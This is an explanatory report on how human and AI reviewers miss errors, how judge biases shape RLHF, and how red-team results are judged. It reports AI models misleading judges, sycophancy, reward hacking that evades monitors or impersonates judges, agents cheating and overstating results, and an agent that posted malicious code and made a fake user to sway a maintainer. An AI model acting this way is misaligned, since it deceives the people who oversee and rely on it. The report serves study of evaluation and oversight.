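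*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers across science and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

An invented citation shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked the reference up, and they may not have checked other things either. It doesn't make the paper's findings wrong. The NeurIPS organisers pointed out that authors may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

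### Disputed answers in an expert-written exam

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote to test AI models. Other specialists reviewed the questions but didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. It had an AI agent search the scientific literature for evidence on the answers, and human experts checked a sample of the agent's verdicts. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have only ever made a few atoms of it, and it is probably a solid. In their own audits, the exam's organisers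 put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% for the public questions overall. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, because the second expert may be mistaken.

The organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed, which made wrong answer keys much more common. When a model correctly answers a question with a wrong key, it is marked as failing, so the question is kept. Suppose that specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter then removes 760 sound questions and none of the faulty ones. Of the 240 that remain, 50 have wrong keys, or 21%, up from 5% of those submitted. The reviewers, who had five minutes per question, therefore faced a much higher error rate than the specialists' accuracy would suggest.

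### A proof that specialists accepted for decades

Formalizing a mathematical proof comes close to a complete search for its errors. Someone rewrites every definition and step in a language that a computer program can check, and the program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, and the classification is the complete list of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

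Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines in the proof language Lean. The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes most of them as minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and conditions the author forgot to state. Another 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result needed to show that the classification's list is complete. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depends. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it in a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

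The specialists were therefore right about the classification, though wrong about part of the argument for it. They had good reasons to believe the theorem without relying on every line of the proof, such as how well it fitted with everything else they knew about groups. One noteworthy problem per about 440 pages is a low rate for such difficult material.

Lean checked every step the formal proof needed, so this count of errors is far more complete than a list of forged paintings, which come to light by accident. It still isn't a miss rate, because nobody recorded how many mistakes referees and colleagues had caught before or after publication. Specialists could have found half of the errors or nearly all of them. The example is also weak evidence about fields where a conclusion can't be reached another way if the original argument fails. If a drug trial assigned its patients unfairly, for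 instance, there may be no other route to the same result.

### Why careful readers miss things

Most reviewers check only a sample of the work, because checking all of it would take too long. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up 10 at random has a 20% chance of including it. In practice, reviewers naturally choose references that look odd, and invented ones seldom do. Yin found that invented citations disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent, and a reviewer is probably less likely to look up a familiar name. Similarly, the researchers who judged the altered laboratory images did no better than guessing, because nothing about the false images stood out.

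Language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, which may make errors harder for experts to notice, and training on human approval can hide those errors further. But there is little evidence that fluent AI advice misleads experts more than clumsy advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible and notes that none of the studies it reviewed had tested it directly. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment made errors after seeing only a suggested category, not fluent prose.

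People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If one paper in a hundred contained an invented citation, a reviewer who handled five papers a year would see one about once in twenty years, and most people would stop looking up references after years of finding nothing. The experiments with planted errors used far more errors than experts usually meet, such as nine major errors in a paper or three bad recommendations in six, so the same people may be less vigilant at work than they were in the tests.

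When AI advice is rarely wrong, people also come to trust it more. Ten correct suggestions were enough to establish the mammogram system's credibility before it began to make errors. A system that is right 99% of the time gives its users a much longer run of correct advice and much less practice at catching errors. Deferring to such a system is reasonable on average, so telling people to be more careful is unlikely to achieve much. The Pakistani doctors' course had covered critical evaluation of AI output, but they still did worse with faulty advice than with sound advice.

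### AI critics as a second reader

Developers have tried using AI models to find the errors that people miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an early attempt at OpenAI. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, and the company used these examples to train a critic model. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, people preferred the critic's comments to a human reviewer's 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless, but it sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

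Errors in scientific papers were harder to find. Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of the others may have been real, because nobody had a full list of the papers' errors.

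Later in 2025, Bianchi and colleagues got much better results in *To Err Is Human* with a checker based on GPT-5. It looked for mistakes where the right answer is clear, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated figure in a table. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263 (83%). In papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025, the checker reported almost six mistakes per paper, most of them minor. The jump from 6% to 83% exaggerates the progress, because the earlier study gave credit only for particular serious errors, while this one counted any verifiable mistake. Both models are also old by late 2026.

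False alarms still occur. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes another project in which AI agents translated a long proof into Lean, this time of a result in quantum computing theory. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to check that it proves the intended theorem. Between April and June 2026, agents and reviewers filed 25 notes about suspected discrepancies between the paper and the formal version. Nine were false alarms. The team resolved thirteen by repairing the formalisation and three by correcting formal theorem statements.

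The project required anyone who filed a note to isolate the step in question and give either a counterexample or the smallest claim that someone could show to be false. This made the false alarms easier to deal with, because a specialist can settle such a complaint without rechecking the whole proof or deciding how far to trust the critic.

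## What judges' errors do to models trained on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges usually pick the better of two outputs for the same request. A reward model learns from thousands of these choices and then scores outputs that no judge has seen. Training another model to get high scores can magnify the judges' mistakes, because it pushes that model towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

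The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for outputs A and B. The probability depends only on the gap between them. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. If A leads by 1 point, judges should pick it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2.2 points, 90%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, without any information about which output was really better. If judges tend to pick longer answers, length raises an answer's score whether or not it improves the answer.

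### Random slips and shared tastes

Judges' random slips do little damage. If careful judges would choose output A over output B 90% of the time, but every judge accidentally reverses 20% of verdicts, A wins 74% of the comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The gap between the outputs' fitted scores shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1, but A still scores higher, as it would at any slip rate below 50%. The developer can make up for the slips with more data. At a 20% slip rate, it takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons of two closely matched outputs to be equally sure which one careful judges prefer.

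Judges' slips do more harm when they affect some qualities of an answer more than others. Most people can see at a glance whether an answer is tidy, but checking its accuracy takes work. Suppose careful judges value accuracy and tidiness equally. When two answers differ only in one of these qualities, they choose the better answer 90% of the time. If real judges slip and choose the opposite answer in 20% of the accuracy comparisons but in none of the tidiness ones, a standard reward model trained on their choices learns that accuracy adds about 1 point to an answer's score and tidiness adds 2.2. A tidy answer with a mistake then outscores an accurate, untidy one, although careful judges would have rated them equally.

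If all the judges share a bias, adding judges or data only reinforces it. To see how much this can matter, suppose an output's score is the sum of its quality and its undeserved polish, meaning the points it gets for looking good without being better. Quality and polish are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The developer generates 16 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

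On average, the best of 16 draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The score's standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, so the winner's score is about 2.5 points above average (1.77 × 1.41). Quality and polish contribute equally to the variation, so each accounts for half of the gain, or 1.25 points, and the half from polish is not a real improvement. Judges who ignored polish would have picked an output 1.77 points above average in quality, so the bias also reduces the real improvement by about half a point.

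The false share of the gain, the part that comes from polish, depends on how much polish varies compared with quality. If polish varied half as much, that share would be only a fifth. It should be largest in work whose content judges can't check, because quality then has less influence on their verdicts.

Polish can also conflict with quality, as when an honest answer needs caveats that make it read less smoothly. The table shows the average result of picking the best of 16 in each case.

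| Relation between polish and quality | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, equally variable | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| In conflict (correlation −0.5), equally variable | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| In sharper conflict (correlation −0.75), polish twice as variable | 2.5 | −0.6 | 3.1 |

A mild conflict slows the improvement in quality but doesn't reverse it. In the bottom row, the winning output is worse than average. The score rises by 2.5 points in both the top and bottom rows, so a developer who looked only at the score could not tell the two cases apart.

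Training on human preferences can spread a trait even if no judge likes it, as long as the trait tends to accompany quality. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes an experiment with a model whose biased answers also tended to be its better ones. The annotators had no preference for the bias itself. The bias appeared in 20% of single answers, 60% of answers picked as the best of 16, and all answers after full training on the preferences.

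Training changes what the model produces, so it can go further than picking from 16 outputs. The model may write answers unlike any that the judges compared, and the reward model's scores for those answers are little more than guesses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises work by Gao and colleagues in which true performance got worse as a model was optimised harder against an imperfect reward model.

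### Confident, agreeable and convincing answers

The best-known experiments on judges' biases in AI training date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They instructed models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. The crowdworkers who judged the answers didn't see these instructions. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

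Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers' own check found fewer. Crowdworkers also rated assertive answers higher for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), though this may be partly because good answers sound more assertive.

In a separate test, refusing to answer lowered the overall mark most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Accuracy may therefore have had little effect on the mark partly because people found it hard to check.

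*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's human preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answers the human judges had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But judges also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

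The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model, on 266 common misconceptions. When a user stated one, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who made the same comparison without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

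In one test, selecting answers with this reward model reduced sycophancy, but far less than an ideal judge did. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, then used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers for each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the ideal judge, which always preferred the truth, chose them. During the actual training of Claude 2, however, some kinds of sycophancy increased.

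In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether training a model on human feedback made people worse at judging its outputs. They distinguished three rewards: true correctness, the verdict of a person with limited time, and the automatic score that developers use in training. The automatic score imitates the person's verdict, including its weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit the score may also learn to fool people.

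In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

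| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model fitted to human verdicts on similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Story questions | Model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

After training, the models' accuracy hardly changed, but people approved their outputs more often. Before training, the arguments for wrong answers were sometimes nonsensical or contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics. The faulty programs became harder to read and passed every test the judges wrote. The judges put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests.

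### What researchers have found since

Wen and colleagues' training setup was unusual, though they presented it as ordinary. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut off the stories so early that the model could not have answered 86% to 88% of the questions during training. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right, and the model could not learn to answer correctly.

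When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model that could read whole stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether people would still accept more wrong answers from the repaired version. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real judges often can't check everything. This is true of some grading, but the paper doesn't mention this reason. Although the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, it is good evidence of what happens when a grader can assess only plausibility. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

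*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. Most of it was already there after the models had learned from large amounts of text and been trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Training on preferences often added little or nothing. The example answers greatly outnumbered the preference data, and the four most sycophantic datasets for every model consisted of example answers. Sharma and colleagues had suspected something like this, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

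The preference data also looks less biased than it once did. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, accounting for whether the user was right. Preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. The pressure to agree varied with the topic and with how the developer collected the choices.

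Collecting opinions from both sides of a debate may not remove the pressure on a model to agree with its users. If left-wing users prefer left-wing answers and right-wing users prefer right-wing ones, the average answer may be politically neutral, but both groups still reward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mathematically for Bradley-Terry reward models. In an idealised case with unlimited data, whether the reward model favours agreement on a given request depends on whether judges prefer an agreeing answer to a disagreeing one for that request.

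Better judges would therefore probably remove only part of a model's sycophancy. But these results concern flattery, which an attentive judge can often recognise. They are much less reassuring about errors that judges can't see, such as a wrong dose in a well-written treatment plan.

### Whether experts are better teachers

In their own field, experts should catch more errors than crowdworkers. Hosking and colleagues found more factual mistakes than their crowdworkers did, although they may have taken more care because they were checking their own experiment. Experts can also have better taste. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained writers disliked clichéd AI fiction, while lay readers were divided. A reward model would have learned to penalise clichés from the writers' judgements, and would have learned much less from the lay readers'.

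Experts are expensive, though, so developers hire fewer of them. Suppose that judges' liking for long answers varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1. The average among 100 crowdworkers will typically be about 0.1 away from the general average, and the average among four specialists about 0.5 away, so the reward model will reflect much more of the specialists' personal taste. If the budget allows only one specialist per item, the developer also can't use disagreement between judges to spot doubtful verdicts.

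Specialists who learned from the same textbooks may all reward an outdated treatment, and hiring more of them won't correct the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that working conditions could also affect the trained model if they shift all the raters' judgments in the same direction, but it treats this as a plausible risk rather than an established one.

Unearned certainty can also make a bias more uniform. Researchers barely agree about the quality of AI-written proposals unless only their most confident preferences are counted, and developers may be tempted to filter training data the same way. But if confidence comes from a shared rule of thumb, this filter removes the judgments of people who doubt the rule and leaves those that follow it. In Wen and colleagues' study, judges of the trained model's answers about stories accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence.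 Judges of the programs mostly reported no more than 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew that programs often have hidden bugs. The payment scheme discouraged answers of 50%, so these figures are only a rough guide to what the judges believed.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a request also judges the answers. If so, developers should be wary of having specialists grade answers to questions they wrote, and could have them swap questions at little cost.

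### AI graders that learn from experts

A developer who can't afford enough expert judgments can train an AI grader, such as a reward model or a language model that marks answers in words, to imitate the experts. Like Goldberg's statistical models of clinicians, the grader can be more accurate than the experts it imitates because it averages out their random errors, but it can't average out errors they share.

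Suppose experts slip at random on 10% of outputs. They also don't know about one kind of mistake, which occurs in 10% of outputs, so they pass those outputs unless they happen to slip. They are right about 82% of the time. A grader that learns their judgments perfectly, without the slips, is right 90% of the time, but it passes every output with the unfamiliar mistake. A developer who compares the grader with fresh expert verdicts will find 90% agreement, the highest possible, and no sign of a problem. A model trained against this grader isn't penalized for the mistake, and will make it more often if that is easier than getting the answer right.

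The programming experiment hints at this. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two simple tests because that resembled how their judges worked. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as the judges' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), while true correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The reward imitated the judges closely, and training on it produced programs that fooled them.

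AI graders also have weaknesses that don't come from experts. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes using AI reviewers to assess AI agents' work on long, difficult projects. The reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor guides to real progress, partly because runs in which agents cheated and overstated their results looked better despite achieving less. The reviewers also missed much more of the cheating when they weren't told to look for it.

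Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that recent leading models still engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Penalising the cheating that an AI monitor detects can make matters worse, because the cheating that remains is the kind the monitor can't detect. Models trained against AI judges have learned faults too subtle for the judge to notice, and some have impersonated the judge.

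Hu and colleagues propose letting the model learn from the detected cheating, but only in a separate set of parameters that the developer deletes afterwards. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

### Tests, rubrics and weights for judges

When a computer can check an answer, training doesn't have to rely on a judge's impression of it. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. But a weak test can miss errors just as a weak judge can. In one example, a model trained on two simple tests wrote a program that passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set. Computer-checked proofs are safer, but no computer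 can check a legal brief or a research plan in this way.

Having judges mark each requirement in a rubric separately should prevent a single overall verdict from hiding factual errors, but it may not stop a confident tone from misleading them. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were misled by tone even though they answered a separate yes-or-no question about each type of error. In another check, the crowdworkers saw some answers that belonged to a different request. They rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also wrongly marked them as less factual, apparently because a bad first impression carried over from one question to the next. The researchers think precise instructions, more examples and training would only partly reduce this effect.

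A rubric also gives the model a list of ways to earn points. The models that Epoch AI graded against its employee standard tended to succeed on the easier requirements, and training on the total score would encourage this pattern. A developer could make the essential requirements compulsory, so that good formatting can't make up for a wrong conclusion.

A developer can also estimate how reliable each judge is while fitting the reward model. This adds one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry formula:

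P(judge j prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(b_j × (r_B − r_A)))

A judge with b_j = 1 follows the scores as the original formula assumes. A judge with b_j near 0 chooses almost at random, and their verdicts barely affect the scores. In the earlier example, a judge who reversed 20% of verdicts would have a b_j of about 0.5. Weighting judges this way makes better use of the data than counting every verdict equally.

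Weighting judges by their estimated reliability works well against careless judges but can backfire when judges share a bias, because the estimates are normally based on how well judges agree. If three lawyers overlook a new filing deadline and a fourth notices it, the three would get high reliability scores and the fourth a low one. Weighting judges by their results on items with known answers avoids this, if other people established those answers.

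### Christiano's warning about gamed grading

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, thinks that models gaming their grades could end in disaster. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He argues that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more capable (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

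Christiano's main example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code to complete its task, and when a human maintainer stood in its way, it created a false user to persuade the maintainer that the change was reasonable. The agent was trying to manipulate a person in the position of a judge, but the example doesn't establish that training on human ratings taught it to do this.

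His three-year forecast also depends on how quickly AI improves. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview Patel (2026) published that month, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

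## What red-team experts can conclude from the failures they find

Developers also rely on human judgment to decide whether a trained model is safe enough to release. Red-teamers decide where to look for failures, which outputs count as failures, how serious each one is, and what it means if they find none. They can be overconfident at every step. Good judgment later can't make up for a poor search, because a team that never tests a model's coding won't find the failures there.

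### Where to look

Even a very large search for failures can leave big gaps. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models from 324 crowdworkers. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a single template with small changes. The researchers saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code, although the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic staff had also informally found a successful type of attack that was missing from the dataset.

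Specialists know better than crowdworkers what would be dangerous in their field, but to search well they also need a sense of what AI models can do. The Forecasting Research Institute tested that sense in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

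The mistake also affected the experts' estimates of danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that score. AI soon reached it, so by the experts' own reasoning the higher figure applied.

Experts later made the opposite mistake about how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of an eight-week trial. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet.

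| | Novices who would complete all three core tasks, internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn. Their estimate of AI's effect accounted for only a small part of the error. They expected AI to add about 10 percentage points, and the superforecasters expected about 8. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the difference between the forecasting groups is uncertain. The trial was also small, with about five people succeeding in one arm and four in the other. It can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, and the models it tested are now old.

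A red team may fail to test a dangerous ability if it underestimates the model, or call a harmless output serious if it overestimates what a novice could do with it. The virology results are a reason to worry about both misjudgments, because experts made them despite knowing the subject.

### Whether an output counts as a failure

Ganguli and colleagues also measured how well people agreed on whether an attack had worked. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attacker's success from 0 to 4. Agreement among the reviewers and attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to "success" or "failure", and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' own ratings. If reviewers counted 35% of attacks as successes, agreement of 0.55 would mean that two of them gave the same verdict about 80% of the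 time, compared with about 55% by chance.

Some disagreements probably came from missing knowledge. The crowdworkers sometimes asked about weapons or drugs, and judging whether the answers were dangerous would have required a chemist's knowledge. People without it may judge danger by how alarming a text sounds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators' harm ratings for the same dangerous content could differ by 100 points depending on its wording.

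Many researchers now use software to decide whether an attack succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. They then had eight automated judges assess the same 1,040 responses from two older Meta models. The share of responses judged to be successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model.

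All eight automated judges agreed on 928 of the responses (89%), but nearly all of these were easy rejections. The judges split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had counted as successful attacks. Two of the judges also disagreed about which model was easier to attack.

| Judge | Successful attacks on Llama 2 | Successful attacks on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
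| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The human annotator found little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews by Llama 3, while OpenAI's tool had flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. These were mostly plain errors, but other disagreements came from different ideas of harm. One model, asked for fake news, wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear, which some judges counted as harmful and others as parody. Which judgment is reasonable depends on whether the test is if the model obeyed or if anyone could be hurt. The human labels came from one person, the paper's first author, so they are useful for comparison but can't be treated as the correct answers.

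Even with a perfect judge, two studies may count different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken some comparisons of attack success rates to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. If a request makes a model fail 1% of the time, a study that tries it once has a 1% chance of recording a failure, while a study that tries it 100 times and counts any failure has a 63% chance. The second study's model would look far more dangerous, even if both studies had tested the same one.

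### How serious a failure is

Experts can disagree about danger even within their own profession. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They trained together for 90 minutes, then rated each response on eight five-point scales. Their reliability as individual raters ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. If the responses were all of similar quality, that would lower these figures, because the measure depends on how well raters tell responses apart.

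But the psychiatrists also had different standards. One scale measured how clearly a response set out the AI's limits. Of the 170 responses that one psychiatrist scored 4 on this scale, another scored 163 a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging their scores gives a 3, which neither thought was correct, and hiring more psychiatrists wouldn't settle who was right.

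The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that might encourage suicidal thoughts than about most other kinds, so their ratings were less dependable where mistakes could be deadly. They also barely distinguished a harm's severity from its likelihood (the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91). A red team needs to separate these, because a developer may respond differently to a rare but catastrophic failure than to a common, minor one.

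Clinicians can agree much better when a rubric settles such questions in advance. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated chats, many with users at risk of suicide. The rubric covered specific behavior, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. Agreement was 0.77 after correcting for chance, and all three clinicians gave the same rating about 75% of the time.

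The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, trained together and received feedback between batches, which probably helped. Only evidence about real users could show that a chatbot that scores well keeps more people safe.

High agreement can also hide disagreements that matter. Annotators in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) agreed well about harm, at 0.80. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators who disagreed were usually only one step apart, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". A one-step difference has little effect on an average score, but it can determine whether the model failed if a developer counts every mildly harmful output as a failure.

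### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts and sees no failures. If the attempts are independent and the model fails at rate p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1% and smaller when p is higher. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. More generally, after n independent attempts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

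The rule assumes that the judges recognise every failure. If they recognise only 40%, they will spot failures in 1% of trials when the model fails in 2.5% (0.4 × 2.5% = 1%). The upper limit therefore rises from 1% to 2.5%, and the team would need 750 clean trials to bring it back to 1%. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial reports no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

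The 40% is itself an estimate. If it came from judges catching four of ten planted failures, the true share they catch could be as low as 12%, which would raise the limit to about 8%. Medical journals' experiments with planted errors give reason not to assume that experts catch most of them.

The trials must also be independent and representative of the situations that the claim covers. Hand-picked trials are usually neither. An expert might write 300 prompts, with 30 variations on each of ten ideas. If all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the expert has effectively run only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26%.

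Experts also choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often ordinary users will see a failure. For example, 20 failures in 300 hand-picked attempts don't mean that the model fails 7% of the time in normal use. A clean result is more reassuring than the rule suggests if the prompts are harder than ordinary ones, and less reassuring if the experts looked in the wrong places, but the team can't tell which from the clean result alone.

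Even a sound upper limit of 1% on the failure rate may be far too high. A model that answers a million requests a day could fail 10,000 times a day within that limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 520 clean trials are about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. The same clean result is therefore good evidence that a developer has halved a common failure, but almost no evidence that it has halved a rare one.

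A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes good behavior harder to interpret.

Skilled red-teamers can learn more from fewer attempts, but only if their methods work much better on unsafe models than on safe ones. In Kaur's example, a campaign would find a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Getting equally strong evidence from a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 prompts if the question were whether the failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. A campaign that succeeded against 90% of both safe and unsafe models would have a high success rate but would not help tell them apart.

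### How many failures remain

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, can also estimate how many failures two red teams have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 failures and another finds 15, with five in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's failures, so its 15 are probably about a quarter of all the failures there are:

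total ≈ (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

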